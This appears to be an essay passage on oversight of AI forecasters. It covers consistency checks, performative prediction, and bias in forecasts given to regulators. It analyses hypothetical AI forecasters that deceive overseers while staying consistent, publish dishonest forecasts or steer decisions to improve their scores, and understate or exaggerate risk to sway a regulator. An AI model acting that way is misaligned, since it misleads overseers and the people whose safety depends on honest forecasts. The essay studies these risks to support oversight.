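The strongest evidence against a lasting lead is how quickly forecasting tools spread. Anyone can already buy forecasts from FutureSearch, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that the large AI companies will copy what the specialists have built. Hobbyists and students built most of the best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. If Lightning Rod's claim is right, a good forecaster needs very little hardware, which would make it easy for an agency to hide one and for its rivals to run their own.

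Trading on a forecast reveals part of it, because everyone can see the price move. Large traders reveal more, because the markets have limited capacity. A government that stays out of the market can keep its forecast private, but to benefit from it, the government has to act in some other way, such as moving ships or stockpiling medicine, which rivals may also notice.

A rival who expects to be predicted can also become less predictable. Suppose a raider will attack one of two harbours and the defender can guard only one. If the raider usually attacks the northern harbour, a good forecaster will find the pattern. But if the raider tosses a coin at the last moment, no forecaster can expect to be right more than half the time. Weather and crop yields cannot respond to being forecast in this way, so forecasts of them should keep their value for longer.

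Deception could be worse than unpredictability. Suppose the dangers in the factory example are attacks by a rival, who learns to plant false reports that make half of the safe cases look dangerous. The group that looks dangerous now contains three-quarters of the cases, and the average chance of an attack in it falls from 25% to about 18%. Protecting that group would now cost more than it saves. A company that didn't notice and kept protecting it would spend an average of $8.1 million per case, more than if it had relied on the public forecast. AI forecasters that read everything online seem especially vulnerable to planted reports, but this calculation is hypothetical and doesn't show that anyone has fooled one this way.

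These arguments suggest that a firm with many routine decisions has more to gain from better forecasts than a state facing a clever opponent. The firm can check the forecasts against dozens of outcomes a year, and most of its risks don't come from an opponent who adapts to its decisions.

Institutions may also ignore good forecasts, as the intelligence agencies did. Astral Codex Ten raises the hope that people will trust a well-known AI brand more than an unfamiliar panel of experts, but is pessimistic overall, because people already repeat false claims that they could correct by quickly asking a chatbot. It also gives the hypothetical example of defence analysts quoting AI forecasts in presentations to support a new fighter jet. An agency that quotes only the forecasts it likes could appear to use AI while making the same decisions as before.

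Decision-makers may find a forecast easier to ignore if they had no part in making it. Harford argues that much of the value of scenario planning comes from experts and decision-makers thinking through together what might happen. Officials who have done this may already know what they would do if a risk rose from 15% to 25%, whereas a minister who receives only the new number still has to work that out.

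## Superhuman forecasting and human oversight

People can check a weaker forecaster's work by redoing it, but not a better forecaster's, because a forecast that looks wrong to them may be right. Outcomes eventually show who was better, but only over many questions, and a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. Wilson found that a whole summer tournament could not show whether the Pros or the best bots were better. Comparing forecasts of rare dangers takes much longer. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of many similar facilities a 3% chance of a serious accident this year, and safety inspectors give each a 1% chance. Even if the AI is exactly right, it would take about 1,160 independent cases for its expected lead in Brier score to exceed two standard errors.

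### Looking for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a way to test forecasters without knowing the outcomes. People can often tell that two forecasts cannot both be right, even when nobody can tell whether either one is. An AI that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

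*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a contradiction between forecasts by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose an AI gives the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance each of winning the same election, and its owner trades at those prices. A trader sells the owner a $1 contract on each party, for a total of $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. Whichever of the two parties wins, the AI's average Brier score is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving each party 50%. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

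*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a real model's forecasts of a share price. The model put the chance of a small fall the next day at 40.00%, the chance of a small rise at 38.33%, and the chance of one or the other at 81.67%. The first two add up to only 78.33%. If contracts paying $1 on each outcome were priced at these forecasts, a trader who bought the first two and sold the third would gain 3.3 cents whatever the share price did.

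The table shows four of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting platforms. A failure is a contradiction at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The last two columns show how closely models' contradictions tracked their Brier scores, with 1 being a perfect match.

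| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, questions written from news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

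Conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy, and overseers most need such a guide for conditional forecasts because these take so long to score. Suppose an AI forecasts a 20% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and a 50% chance that a safety bill passes. It puts the chance of an accident at 10% with the bill and 20% without it. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 15%, not 20%. Overseers can spot the inconsistency immediately, even though one of the two conditional forecasts can never be scored because its condition won't be met.

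Harder consistency checks may stay useful as models improve. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 contradicted itself badly on 11% of pairs of opposite questions, compared with 53% for the older GPT-3.5. On checks of Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, the rate fell only from 69% to 59%.

Even superhuman systems can give contradictory answers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of them, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A targeted search for failures found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling. An occasional contradiction shows that at least one of the conflicting answers is wrong,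 but the system can still outperform people overall.

Newer models differ widely in consistency. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 of them on share-price questions and found that a trader could exploit contradictions between a model's forecasts for a guaranteed profit of 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more consistent models were usually more accurate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15, but mentioning that "my phone battery is at 70%" made the model's contradictions worse. They almost vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 related events in one query. Overseers testing a forecaster should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, since a model given them together can make its answers consistent.

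### Why a consistent forecaster can still be wrong

Consistency checks compare forecasts with one another, not with actual outcomes, so a forecaster can pass them and still be inaccurate. One who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but contains no contradiction. Consistency and accuracy may be correlated across models mainly because more capable models tend to be better at both.

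Forcing a model's forecasts to agree with one another is an unreliable way to improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks the system targeted, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate. Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. Serious contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but those between answers to reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%.

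In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results by also using the reasoning behind each forecast. They took GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions, generated related questions, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, which suggests that much of the 9.3% may have come from doing more research on each question.

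Training models for accuracy may also make them more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training models on the outcomes of their forecasts also reduced contradictions. Training directly on consistency checks is riskier, because a model could learn to pass them without learning anything about the world.

A forecaster that deliberately misleads people could also pass consistency tests. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these tests might expose lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That is plausible for people and weak models, but a system much more capable than its overseers might easily keep its lies consistent across every question they thought to ask.

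Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers can use them to compare models now and, once the questions resolve, find out whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over several years.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring a forecast against the outcome assumes that the forecast did not affect the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts that do affect the outcome performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers another way.

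The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible, according to a later review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023). Three scholars replied that a forecast can still be right if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. Such a forecast always exists if the chance changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

But a forecaster may have no incentive to give it. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast *f* that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors' reactions make the true chance *t* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*. The self-confirming forecast solves *f* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*, so it is 0.5. The expected Brier score is

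(*f* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*) = 0.25 − 0.6(*f* − 0.5)².

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Cost of being wrong, (*f* − *t*)² | Remaining uncertainty, *t*(1 − *t*) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

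The only honest forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0% or 100% is false, but the error adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, and the announcement makes the outcome much easier to predict. The two extremes also score equally well, although announcing 0% nearly prevents the bank run and announcing 100% nearly guarantees it. If the true chance were 0.12 + 0.8*f* instead, announcing a certain bank run would score best.

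Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for any scoring rule that normally gives honest forecasts the best score, not just the Brier score, there are cases where a dishonest forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

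Much weaker influence can still distort a warning. If the true chance of an accident is 0.09 + 0.1*f*, where *f* is the forecast, the honest forecast is 10%, but the best-scoring one is 5%, which understates the danger by nearly half. The incentive to give the dishonest forecast is small, though, because it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.002.

An AI forecaster would also need to learn that influencing events can raise its score. Hudson (2024) suggests in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this could happen if a model compares possible answers by their expected scores, or if competition favours models whose forecasts happened to shape events. Training on past events doesn't directly reward influence, because new forecasts can't change those events. The concern is based on mathematics and simple simulations rather than observed misbehaviour by AI forecasters.

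### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train the model without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. Developers record how likely the event became after the last forecast, set the next forecast to that probability, and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 90% moves to 82%, then to 75.6%, and eventually to 50%.

This can still lead to a bad result when more than one forecast would confirm itself. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be right if the newspaper published them. Repeated adjustment leads to 10% from just below 60% and to 90% from just above it. A perfectly accurate forecaster could therefore cause a bank run because of where its training happened to start. Perdomo (2025) similarly concludes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate social forecasts are always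 possible but often undesirable. Such cases also complicate consistency checks, because two sessions might answer 10% and 90% to the same question, and either answer would have been right if the newspaper had published it.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but using such a rule might require paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. No rule can achieve this for questions with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found simple rules that deter manipulation, but in a model where users can also audit the forecaster.

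Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, any forecast that gives just one probability is wrong. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast has no other effect, such as frightening people into staying at home.

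Conditional forecasts also give the AI a new way to influence events, by steering the decision. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses plan A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead reports a 20% chance for plan A and is honest about plan B, the decision-maker chooses plan B, and the forecaster gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.1875. Because nobody tries plan A, no outcome can show that the forecast for it was false.

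Hudson solves this by having two AI forecasters compete, with each scored by how far it beats the other. The decision-maker believes the more optimistic forecast for each plan. Steering the decision towards plan B no longer improves a forecaster's relative score, because it makes the task easier for both by the same amount. And if both give plan A a 20% chance, either can win by reporting the true chance instead. The decision-maker then chooses plan A, where the honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34.

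The proof assumes that both forecasters have the true probabilities, and Hudson's tests used a simulation with only eight possible actions. Two forecasters with the same blind spot could also make the same mistake about plan A, and neither would detect it, even though the contest would reward either one for correcting it.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to score a forecast only by how far it was from the true chance it produced. The third column of the table above shows this score, with 50% doing best. Nobody observes the true chance, but if there are two independent outcomes under the same conditions, multiplying the forecast's errors on the two gives, on average, the square of that distance. That could work for thousands of similar loans, but not for a one-off event such as a particular bank's collapse.

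### What overseers could gain

AI forecasters could also make oversight cheaper. FutureSearch's system cost $8 per question. At that price, a regulator could ask 200 questions about possible AI incidents every week for about $83,000 a year. It might ask whether a particular AI agent will cause a reported data breach within a month, or whether users will get around a new model's safeguards. If one of the probabilities rose suddenly, the regulator could look into that risk first.

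Successful warnings would make the forecaster look bad, however. Suppose it correctly gives each of 20 possible incidents a 50% chance, and the regulator's response halves each risk. About five incidents then happen instead of ten, and the forecaster appears to have exaggerated. The regulator could instead ask how likely each incident is if nobody responds, but it would have to ignore some warnings to test those forecasts properly. That might be acceptable for minor faults but not for serious dangers.

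People have already tried forecasting the effects of policies. Metaculus describes a two-day workshop where its Pro forecasters and subject experts assessed policies for reducing AI risk. AI could do this far more often, comparing dozens of versions of a rule before anyone drafts it. Alexander says FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, although the evidence that AI does them well is weak. He thinks AI forecasts could quickly influence policy and grant decisions in AI safety, where many people already take forecasting seriously.

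It is less clear whether they should. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* expresses doubt that superforecasters' skill carries over to the AI questions that matter most for decisions. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters whose records come from forecasting elections and economic statistics.

Developers' safety claims may be a better place to start, because overseers can turn some of them into questions that can be answered quickly. If a developer says that its safeguards are robust, a regulator can ask the AI how likely outside testers are to defeat them within two weeks, and then hire testers to try. Suppose ten of 100 such claims are false, and inspectors have time to check only ten. If they choose at random, they will find one false claim on average. If they check the ten that the AI rates most likely to be false, and four of those are false, they will find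 four. They should still check a few at random, because otherwise they won't find the false claims that the AI missed.

Claims about rare accidents take longer to test. Suppose a developer says that each of its releases has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in its first year, and an AI forecaster says 10%. If the developer is right, the chance of two or more incidents from 20 independent releases is less than 2%. If the AI is right, it is about 61%. Two incidents would be strong evidence against the developer's estimate, but they might come too late.

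### Over-reliance, shared errors and a stake in the decision

When a forecaster is usually right, people stop checking its forecasts. Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, reports that experienced economic policymakers raised this worry when the Harvard economist Jason Furman made claims about AI's abilities in policy work. Harford compares relying on an AI forecast to having a language model write an essay, because in both cases the user skips the thinking. He adds that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, a benefit they would lose if they only read an AI's forecasts.

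Overseers who start from the AI's forecast and hardly change it would also lose most of the value of a second opinion. A second opinion can be valuable even if it is less accurate, mainly because overseers make different mistakes from the AI. A simple precaution is for them to write down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

AI forecasters tend to share errors, as the bots in Metaculus's tournaments did, so consulting several of them doesn't replace independent judgement. One shared error that matters for oversight is underestimating AI progress. Shared errors are most dangerous when the regulator's forecaster and the product under review use the same underlying model, since both may miss the same risk.

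The forecaster, or the company that runs it, may also have a stake in the decision. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident if its developer releases it now, and a 5% chance after a three-month delay. The regulator will require the delay only if it cuts the risk by more than ten points. A forecaster biased towards the developer could put the risk of immediate release at 12%. The delay would then appear to cut the risk by only seven points, and the regulator would allow immediate release. The false forecast worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0064, and there is an 80% chance that no serious incident follows, which would make the forecast look reasonable.

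A forecaster that optimizes only its accuracy score has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the danger of immediate release. A delay would make the outcome easier to predict, improving the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.0475. Making the forecaster independent of the developer would remove the incentive to understate the danger but not the incentive to exaggerate it. A regulator could guard against both by using AI forecasts to choose most of its inspections and picking the rest at random, so that no forecast could guarantee that a model avoids inspection.
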